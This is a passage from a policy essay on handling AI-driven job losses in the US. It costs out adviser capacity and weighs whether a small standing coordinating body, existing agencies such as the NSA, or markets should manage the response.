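This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one event can disable several steps at once. The US government shutdown in autumn 2025 prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from ever producing an unemployment rate for October. The Federal Reserve doesn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget, so one of its banks would be a good substitute for the Bureau in detecting job losses.

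Delivering help would probably be the hardest step. Giving 700,000 people ten hours of advice each would take seven million hours, or about 4,700 advisers if each spent 1,500 hours a year with clients. No state could recruit and train its share in 21 days, so states would need contracts with retired staff, unions and charities before the crisis. The yearly practice run should include calling some of these people to find out whether they would come.

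The plan also leaves out call-centre workers abroad who serve American companies. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines employs more than 1.5 million people, many of them in such call centres. These workers couldn't claim American benefits, but developers could give the Philippine government the same early warning.

### A coordinating body or existing institutions?

The US already has a temporary coordinating body for AI, which President Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on October 15, 2026, gave it until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Defence undersecretary Emil Michael, another of its leaders, is to build a system for developers to report hacks and other problems (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts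 work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force follows a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

The task force has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, but not on jobs. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). If its work expanded to include job losses, it would also need to consult employers, unions and the state offices that pay unemployment benefits.

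Anthropic has proposed a permanent economic unit with a narrower purpose. The World Internet Conference proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. The case for a standing body is that somebody has to notice when nobody is responsible for a task. It can also keep contacts up to date and give developers one place to report. It need not be large. Before 2000, a small international centre with World Bank funding linked Y2K coordinators in more than 170 countries.

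Existing agencies have legal powers, budgets and trained staff, and a new body can make it less clear who is in charge. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry called the country's emergency planning structures "labyrinthine". VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the most capable models for dangerous flaws. But leaving the work to existing agencies can let their power grow without public debate. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden role in reviewing unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models.

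Markets could arguably handle much of the adjustment, too. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather everything that people know about their own circumstances. For example, a call-centre manager knows things a national task force doesn't, such as which staff could move into sales. The job losses in the example also seem manageable. American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month and hire around five million. Losing 700,000 jobs over a year would add about 58,000 a month, or 3%, to the layoffs. But these losses could come all at once in a few towns with little other work, and employers competing with one another have little reason to warn anyone early.

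The best arrangement is probably a small permanent body that oversees the plan but leaves the tasks to others. It would make sure every task had an owner and a substitute, organise the practice runs and demand overdue reports. States would continue to pay benefits, and employers and workers would arrange most new jobs. Fifty staff at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about $14 for each of the 700,000 people in the example.

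Such a body could also fade away between crises. The White House created a global health security office after the 2014 Ebola outbreak and merged it into another unit in 2018, though officials said its work continued. Congress established a successor in 2022, but by mid-2025 that office had lost nearly all its staff. Publishing the plan, with the name of the person responsible for each task, would at least let reporters, unions and state officials see when a post was vacant.
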